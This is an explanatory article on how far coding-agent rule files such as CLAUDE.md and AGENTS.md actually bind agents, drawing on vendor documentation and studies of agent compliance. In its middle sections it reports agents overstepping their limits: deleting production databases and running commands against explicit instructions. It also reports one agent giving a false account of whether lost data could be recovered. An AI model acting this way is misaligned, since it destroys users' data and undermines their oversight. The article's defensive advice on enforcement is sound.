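Complaints are more revealing because they show what people expected. Anthropic lists "Claude isn't following my CLAUDE.md" among the most common problems with these files. In a post on Replit's forum, *Replit agent has a serious flaw in over-riding instructions*, a user describes starting every prompt with the same rule, which told the agent to discuss its plan and change nothing until the user confirmed. The rule had worked well "until today", when the agent changed the code without asking. The user called this a major flaw in the product, which suggests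 they hadn't expected even occasional lapses.

Yet that user also retyped the rule in every prompt, which suggests some doubt that the agent would follow it otherwise. People can also complain about an ignored rule even if they knew the agent might ignore it, just as they complain about printers they know can jam.

Some experienced users don't believe that a committed rule file is enforced policy. The Cooperative Computing Lab treats its Cursor rules as guidance that the model can drift from. In *Poll*, the programmer Herb Sutter reports regularly hearing from companies about agents that acted after someone had explicitly told them not to. Developers who hear such stories have good reason to doubt that a written prohibition is enough.

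### Why a rule file looks enforced

Many files in a repository make software do something as soon as a developer commits them. A linter's configuration determines which code the linter rejects, and a test server runs the steps in its configuration file. Developers keep rule files in the same repository and propose, review and merge changes to them in the same way. Anthropic advises teams to give CLAUDE.md an owner and review changes to it like code.

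That is sensible advice, but merging a rule has a different effect from merging code. Once a team merges a linter setting, the linter applies it on every run, whereas merging a rule only means that the harness will add its text to the model's context in future sessions. The review shows that the team agrees with the rule, but it can't guarantee that the model will follow it.

Claude Code puts the two kinds of instruction very close together. A project's .claude folder can contain settings.json, whose permission settings the harness applies, and a rules folder full of Markdown, which it only passes to the model. Since at least June 2026, organisations can even put both in one file. The file is managed-settings.json, which administrators install on employees' machines, and it accepts a `claudeMd` entry containing ordinary instructions. A short version might look like this:

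```
{
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true },
  "claudeMd": "Never push directly to main."
}
```

The first entry turns on a sandbox, which confines the agent's commands to a restricted part of the machine. The harness enforces this whatever the model does. The second entry is a sentence about pushing to main that the model will read. It is Anthropic's own example, and Anthropic correctly describes it as a behavioural instruction. But an administrator who opens the file later will find a prohibition in a settings file that ordinary users can't override, and nothing in the entry shows that the agent can ignore it.

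The "Enforce this rule" label on Cursor's dashboard for team rules is more misleading. Cursor explains on its help page that members can't turn off enforced rules in their settings. The setting therefore restricts developers and adds no check on what the agent writes.

If a company enforces the team rule "Never write customers' email addresses to the log", its developers can't switch the instruction off. Their agents could still add code that logs an address, and the dashboard would look the same. But an auditor who sees the word "enforced" in the dashboard could reasonably conclude that the company's software keeps addresses out of its logs.

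The word "apply" causes similar confusion. Cursor's "Always Apply" setting always includes a rule's text in the context. Anthropic wrote in April and June 2026 that developers couldn't exclude an organisation's managed CLAUDE.md, so its instructions would "always apply regardless of individual settings". In both companies' documentation, "apply" means that the model receives the instructions, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the agent will follow them.

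Even the narrower promise about loading was too strong. By late November 2026, Anthropic had replaced it with a warning that a developer can start a session with CLAUDE.md loading turned off, which also stops the managed file from loading.

### How experience reinforces the belief

Rules that match the agent's default behaviour appear to work even when they change nothing. People see these rules followed and come to trust the whole file, including the lines the agent is much more likely to break.

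A rule that never comes up is also never broken. If no task in three months has involved a database migration, the developer sees no violations of the migrations rule, even though the agent has never had to choose between following it and finishing the job.

A developer who writes a rule file also sees only part of what the model receives. When the user on Replit's forum challenged the agent, it replied that an automated reminder to "work independently for up to 1 hour" conflicted with the user's instruction to wait for confirmation. An agent's account of its own instructions may be wrong, but vendors do add instructions that can conflict with a project's rules. Anthropic now advises developers whose rules are failing to check for conflicts with guidance that Claude Code adds, and offers a setting that removes the built-in guidance on commits and pull requests. A rule that seems absolute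 in the file may therefore contradict another instruction in the model's context.

### What vendors say about enforcement

Vendors don't claim that rule files are enforced. Anthropic has distinguished suggestions from enforced rules since at least July 2025, when it wrote in its guide to hooks that encoding a rule as a hook would "turn suggestions into app-level code". This implies that the same rule in a prompt was a suggestion.

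Anthropic's documentation page on CLAUDE.md became more explicit during 2026:

| Version | On the force of CLAUDE.md | What it recommends for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2026 | "context, not enforced configuration" and "not a hard enforcement layer" | Managed settings, in a section for large teams |
| 8 June 2026 | Same wording | Also a hook that runs before a tool call, to block an action whatever Claude decides |
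| 24 November 2026 | Same wording | Also a direct instruction to use the managed CLAUDE.md for guidance and enforce rules with settings such as `permissions.deny` |

The disclaimer stayed the same across the three versions, but the advice on what to do about it improved. In April, the documentation included the warning that there was "no guarantee of strict compliance". For a rule that Claude had ignored, the suggested remedies were to check that the file had loaded, make the instruction more specific, remove contradictions or move the text to the system prompt. These all address wording or delivery, so a developer could try every one and still expect a well-written rule in the right place to hold. By June, the list also included writing a hook for anything that must happen at a fixed point, such as before every commit.

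Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (18 June 2026) says that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that absolutely must not happen. According to the post, Claude usually obeys a written prohibition but may break it when a session runs long, the situation is unclear, or a prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page) redirects it. To enforce such prohibitions, the post recommends hooks and permissions, and managed settings for guardrails that cover a whole organisation.

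Hooks don't always enforce a rule strictly either, because some ask a model to judge the action, while others run a script or call another service. Anthropic says that the harness always triggers a model-based hook at the right moment, but that the hook's verdict depends on Claude's judgement. A team that wants a fixed prohibition needs a hook whose decision comes from ordinary code.

The same post also invites the belief by describing the files in .claude/rules as "for hard constraints" and suggesting that "migrations are append-only" fits best in one of them. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a bad edit to a migration is tolerable, which it often is, because Git can restore the old file before anyone runs the edited one. But readers have to work that out themselves. A hard constraint usually means one that can't be broken, and these files can't guarantee that.

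Cursor's documentation is similarly mixed. Its warning that AI guidance shouldn't be a team's only security control comes directly after the sentence about compliance workflows, so administrators who read the full page will probably see it. The shorter help page omits the warning. It defines a rule as instructions that the agent "follows while working in your project" and says that rules help the agent follow a team's patterns "every time".

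Replit (2025) used stronger language in its changelog entry for 11 July 2025. It called replit.md, its own rule file, "a special configuration file" and said the agent would use it to build "applications that match your exact specifications". A week later, Replit's agent became the best-known example of an agent that ignored written instructions.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

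Lemkin had given the agent written instructions not to act on its own. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) quotes one as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SFist (2025) mentions another, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It isn't clear whether Lemkin put these in replit.md or typed them in the chat, so the case doesn't show that the agent broke a rule in a rule file.

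Fortune describes the freeze as a protective measure meant to prevent changes to production systems (the ones customers use), but no lock seems to have enforced it. Two days after the deletion, Lemkin tried to freeze the code again and concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products like Replit. The agent broke the new freeze seconds after he posted this, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin also complained that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS" not to do something, but in The Register's account this remark follows a story about invented records and doesn't refer to the freeze.

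The agent's access made the deletion possible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and started work on a planning mode in which users could discuss changes without risking their code. Both measures limit what the agent can do, so they don't depend on how well it follows an instruction to stop.

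### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

The PocketOS case is more relevant to rule files. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident at length in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the request. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

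Two sets of written instructions were supposedly in force. One was Cursor's system prompt, from which the agent later quoted a rule prohibiting "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The agent had deleted the volume through Railway's API rather than with a git command, so it violated the rule's evident purpose but not its wording.

The other set was PocketOS's project rules. Crane writes that the company had "explicit safety rules in our project configuration", which probably means a rule file, but he doesn't reproduce them. The agent's reply opens with a line in capitals against guessing, which may have come from those rules. Without their text, it's unclear whether they prohibited what the agent did or only something similar.

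The agent's token gave it far more power than Crane intended. He had created it to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens carried full authority over the account, including the right to delete volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before the deletion. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known this, so PocketOS hadn't knowingly relied on a written rule alone to protect its database.

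Even so, he had counted the rules as protection. He wrote that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", meaning Cursor's prompt and the project rules. Later in the post he concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement has to be in the systems an agent connects to. He may have learned this from the incident, or he may have already known it and still felt that the rules should have given some protection.

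Crane emphasized the agent's written confession, which listed the principles it had violated. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. An agent that can quote a rule word for word has almost certainly received it, so the confession makes a loading failure an unlikely explanation for the git rule. But it is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Lemkin's agent also explained its actions, saying it had "panicked", and it wrongly told him that he couldn't recover his data.

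### Two other cases

In September 2026, Claude Code reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. It had explicit instructions to modify only a test copy, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). It misjudged where the copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged, and it is unclear whether the instructions were in a rule file or the chat.

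If Cross's explanation is right, the agent was trying to follow its rules but was mistaken about which folder it was working in. Even a model that always chose to obey would have deleted the files. Preventing this would have required a limit on where the agent could delete files, and that limit would have had to account for the junction.

Software controls can fail too. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in the chat. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team called this a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Cursor can fix such a bug in its code, but when a model ignores a line in AGENTS.md, the harness has usually worked as its makers intended.

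The measurements of compliance are much better evidence than these incidents against the belief that rule files are enforced. Nobody reports the sessions in which an agent left the database alone, so the incidents don't show how often agents disobey. None of them clearly documents an agent breaking a committed rule that named the exact action it took. They do illustrate the damage an agent with the ability to delete data can do when the only safeguard is a written instruction.

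### When the trust is justified

Developers who trust their rule files are often right about the rules they see in action. Zhu and colleagues found that agents followed one clear rule about the form of a reply in nearly every run, even though the existing code did the opposite. In the commits that Voria and colleagues studied, agents followed over half of the rules every time those rules applied. A developer who assumes the agent will use pnpm tomorrow because it used it today will usually be correct, and checking each command by hand would waste time.

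One could therefore argue that the belief is close enough to the truth for everyday work. The argument holds for style rules, because treating them as enforced does little harm when the agent breaks one. A forbidden default export, for example, can stay in the code until somebody notices it.

The argument is weaker when one failure is expensive. Suppose a company's agents obey a prohibition on 99.9% of the occasions when it applies, which is better than any average compliance rate in the studies of real projects or coding benchmarks. If the rule applies 1,000 times a year and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the year is:

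1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

For the exports rule, that means a 63% chance of spending a minute on a correction at some point in the year. If the rule protects a production database, the same chance applies to an incident like the one at PocketOS. People arrived to collect rental cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping those customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later said it had restored the data.

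## How can a team check that its rules work and keep them current?

A team can test a rule by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the rule and counting how often the agent complies. If a single violation would do serious damage, the team also needs software that checks or blocks the action. The team has to update rules as the code changes, because agents usually work around an outdated rule without correcting the file.

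### Testing a single rule

The test has four steps:

1. Confirm that the harness loads the rule, since a rule can silently fail to load.
2. Run about 20 tasks without the rule to learn the agent's default behaviour. Each task must give the agent an occasion to follow or break the rule.
3. Put the rule back and run the same tasks again, with the same model and a fresh copy of the project each time.
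4. Count the compliant runs in both sets with a script.

The two sets should differ only in the rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against changing two things at once, such as deleting a skill and shortening the prompt. A team that tidies the rest of the file between the two sets can't tell which change made the difference. For the first set, the team also has to remove any copies of the rule elsewhere, such as in a second rule file.

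The script should exclude runs to which the rule did not apply, as Dang and colleagues' checkers do. Comparing its results with a few manual checks is also worthwhile, because nearly three in ten of the scripts that Voria and colleagues inspected were based on a misreading of the rule.

To test a rule that forbids an action, a team needs a task that would be easier to complete by breaking the rule. For the migrations rule, that could be a bug whose quickest fix is to edit an old migration. The agent should work on a copy with no access to live systems.

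Here is an invented result for two of the five example rules, in a project too new to have a pnpm version record the agent could copy from:

| Rule (invented numbers) | Tasks that complied without the rule | Tasks that complied with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Use named exports | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Install packages with pnpm, not npm | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The pnpm rule does much more than the exports rule, although the exports rule looks better in the last column. The agent nearly always used named exports without the rule, so the rule adds little, and a difference of one task could easily be chance. The pnpm rule still fails three times in 20. By the usual 95% interval, that result fits a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Even 20 successes out of 20 would fit a failure rate of up to 17%.

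Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, ran tests of this kind on past failures. Both copies of the project had the same neutral commit message, so the agent couldn't learn from the history whether the fix was present. The computer's clock spoiled one test. The agent read the real date from it, took the deadlines in an old copy of the project to be close, and declined the task in all six runs. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so 40 runs on similarly small tasks would cost about $5.

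### Which rules need more than text

Whether a rule can stay as text depends on whether software can check it and how much harm one violation could do. In the table below, "the build" means the automatic steps that a server runs on every proposed change.

| Rule | Can software check it? | Cost of one violation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use pnpm | Yes, npm leaves its own version record | A minute or two to delete that record | Text alone |
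| Use named exports | Yes, from the code | Almost nothing | A linter |
| Run the tests before finishing | Not from the finished code, but the build can run the tests itself | A broken change reaches a reviewer, or users | Text, and tests in the build |
| Never edit migrations | Yes, from the list of changed files | Copies of the database that no longer match | A permission setting or a hook |
| Ask before adding a dependency | Partly: it can detect a new library, but not whether a maintainer agreed | Outside code that may be unsafe and hard to remove | Text, and a permission setting |

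The pnpm rule can stay as text because a reviewer can easily spot the stray file. If three failures in 20 become a nuisance, the team can make the build reject that file. A linter catches every default export, whoever wrote it, so the team can delete the exports line from the rule file once the linter is in place.

Zarzycki found rules like the third, about verifying work before declaring it done, in 49.7% of projects, more often than rules on any other specific subject. The build should run the tests whether or not the agent has, but the rule is still useful because an agent that runs them can fix a failure before handing over its work.

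To enforce the dependency rule, a team can use a permission setting to block the command that installs new libraries, so that a person has to run it. The agent could still add a library by editing package.json, so the team can also set GitHub to require a named person's approval before anyone merges a change to that file.

A hook for the migrations rule would run before each edit and block changes to files already in db/migrations, while still allowing new migrations. Its error message should name the rule and suggest an alternative, such as adding a new migration, so the agent doesn't just try again. The hook also has to cover shell commands, because an agent can change a file without using its editing tool.

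Blocking forbidden actions deals with only a minority of failures. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, prohibitions and upper limits accounted for 20.8% of failures. Rules that required an action or set a minimum accounted for 77.1%, mainly because they came up over three times as often.

In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) measured how much software checks improve on a rule file alone. GPT-5.2 worked on 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects, with rule files generated from each project's own documentation and settings. With the file alone, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. This rose to 88.3% when software checks reported violations back to the agent, which had up to five rounds to correct them. When a second model criticised the patches instead, 50.3% had no violations. The agent also fixed slightly more bugs with the checks (57.3%) than with the file alone (53.0%).

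The comparison favours the checks, because they both guided the agent and scored the result. Reviewers confirmed only 83% of a sample of violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code. Some of the false alarms occur because Sharma's tool deliberately interprets vague rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on npm and two other package managers.

### One developer's ledger of 118 failures

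*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* mainly records what happened to one person's rules over six weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi keeps job applications, language study and personal administration in a private repository of text files and small scripts, which three AI agent tools edit daily. Whenever an agent made a mistake that might happen again, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a written rule or a software check and logged the reason in a ledger. The ledger lists 118 failures, nearly all from 4 September to 15 October 2026.

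The always-loaded AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. The developer then added a check that limited its size, and it shrank to 1,435 words by the end. But much of the text had only moved to files that load on demand. The combined total grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it by about a third, but it grew by 27% in the next three weeks. Files in other projects also tend to grow, and this case shows that a size limit on the main file doesn't stop the total from growing.

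The next table shows which failures came back. A failure counts as "did not" only if at least seven days passed after the fix without another of the same kind.

| Kind of failure | Total | Came back | Did not | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated documentation | 48 | 13 | 0 | 35 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Fault in an agent tool or its provider | 14 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
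| All others | 36 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 118 | 39 | 8 | 71 |

Of the 47 failures with a known outcome, 39 came back. This overstates the problem, because any later failure of the same broad kind counts as a return. Each new check for outdated documentation stopped the form it targeted, but another form appeared within one to nine days. The developer also found 35 of the 48 documentation failures on a single day, by running two audits of the whole repository.

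One of the software checks, a script, blocked 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders, and all four attempts to force changes onto the shared history. But it also blocked a harmless edit whose text quoted a forbidden command, and it missed a destructive Git command written with an extra option. Another fix, a timer that kept the developer's laptop and server in sync, sometimes moved an agent's unsaved work aside mid-session, which led to file conflicts.

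Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without. In one task, the agent left outdated totals in the documentation in all three runs without the added check. With the check, it corrected them in both runs that it finished. Three other failures didn't occur with or without the fix. The agent declined the fifth task. On the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent gave two inflated time estimates in three runs, both with and without a written rule against them.

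There is very little evidence for the title's claim that lessons outlive the failures behind them. Only one of the replays removed a written rule and gave the agent a real chance to repeat the mistake. In another, the agent had a written ban in both conditions, and in a third, it never tried the command that the check would have blocked. Even the clearest result, three failures out of three in one condition and none out of two in the other, could be due to chance. The original failures happened with different models or tools, so the newer model may not be the reason they stopped.

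The ledger covers a single case, so it is better evidence of how rules and checks can go wrong than of how often they do. One person designed the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the replays and settled the disputed classifications, and the repository isn't an ordinary software project with several developers.

When the agent declined the task, it was following a written instruction to stop and ask before non-essential work when a deadline is near. So an agent can obey a rule to decline work, at least when the user's own files contain it, although the test included no runs without that instruction to compare against.

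### Common defects in rule files

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, drew up a list of six defects from 14 articles of advice and looked for them in 100 popular projects. They found at least one in 91. For four of the defects, a language model flagged candidates and a researcher checked them. The table gives the confirmed counts.

| Defect | Meaning | Files |
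|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that a linter normally checks | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Instructions that matter only for rare tasks | 29 |
| Init fossilization | No change since the first commit | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions that contradict each other | 16 |
| Blind reference | A pointer to another document with no explanation of its purpose | 14 |

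The list shows how often projects depart from common advice, but not whether the defects do harm, because no agent ran with these files. In McMillan's experiment, files of up to 500 lines did not reduce compliance with a single rule, so the 200-line threshold is doubtful. The advice to move rarely needed instructions elsewhere has a little more support. In *TellOnce*, giving agents only the rules relevant to a task reduced violations by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points compared with giving them all the rules.

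Contradictions are the clearest defect, because an agent can't follow both instructions. For example, the rule file for Inkline, a library of interface components, gave two different folders for new components. Contradictions are hard to find automatically. The model flagged 28 files, but 12 were false alarms, so a person has to check the results, preferably starting with the longest files, where contradictions were more common.

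### Outdated rules

Most mentions of files and folders in rule files are correct. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 of them in 3,346 projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. When code moved and made a mention outdated, developers or their agents fixed it in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit. Mentions that weren't fixed tended to stay wrong, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the researchers checked.

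*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found possibly outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. That looks much worse, but the paper counts a repository if even one reference seems outdated, and only 64% of a checked sample were real errors.

Even one outdated line can mislead an agent if most tasks depend on it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each of three real outdated lines left alone, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the harness reported success because of how the agents shortened the output. As a result, the first check of the fix tested nothing in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs.

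The agents nearly always noticed the outdated line in the rule file, ran the right tests and fixed the bug. Sonnet took about two extra steps per run because of the line. Deleting it saved no steps, because the agent then had to work out the command itself, but correcting it removed the extra steps. A second line, about where some code was, had no effect because no task needed that code. No agent edited the rule file in any of the 732 runs, so the same problem would recur in the next session.

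Agents can also do damage by following an outdated convention. In the Python experiment in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Codex changed existing code to fit the rule file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those changes broke the project's original tests. The added sentence that gave existing code priority prevented this. It also required agents to report every inconsistency, and they did so in all 160 runs. A team could use those reports to correct its rules.

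That sentence has a drawback for teams that are deliberately changing their code. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and found that 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written. One project banned a library that its code used in 107 places. Some of these rules describe the code a team wants, and an agent told to follow existing code would probably ignore them. A team should check such a rule against its code before committing it and, if the code breaks the rule, say that it applies only to new code.

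### When to update a rule, and who should review it

Shanto and colleagues suggest reviewing the relevant rules after an agent error, after a change to commands, folders or dependencies, and at regular intervals. They also suggest naming the people responsible in the file.

Software can do part of this work. The build can search the rules for file and function names that no longer exist in the code. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that warns the agent at the start of a session when code has changed but its documentation hasn't. Claude Code's `/doctor` command suggests cutting what the agent could learn from the code from a CLAUDE.md, while keeping the reasons and pitfalls.

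A language model can also look for outdated statements, but it misses many. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested an audit on 47 known outdated statements, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them per run and 64% across three runs. At least 93% of the problems reported in each run were real, so such an audit is useful for finding errors but can't show that a file has none.

People often skip reviewing rule changes. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files. In about 72%, nobody made a substantive comment on the instructions. The true share is probably higher, because the study included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. In 69% of the pull requests, the instructions arrived with other changes, usually code, which can distract the reviewer. Putting a rule change in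 its own pull request avoids that.

AI reviewers missed most of the concerns that human reviewers raised. When Yang and colleagues ran the review functions of Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code on 446 of these pull requests, the tools raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of those concerns. The scoring was strict, and the tools might do better if asked to review only the rules instead of the whole change. But they also commented mostly on formatting and consistency, while people more often pointed out missing information or asked whether a rule should exist. For example, one reviewer at Quarkus, a Java framework, asked whether the project really wanted AI agents to use a certain feature.

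A person who knows the project should approve each new rule. A rule file from a stranger needs the same scrutiny as a stranger's code, because an agent may act on anything in the file.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made a rule necessary and setting a date to retest the rule. On that date, the team can rerun the tasks without the rule. If the agent still does what the rule required just as often, the team can delete it, unless a single violation would do serious damage.
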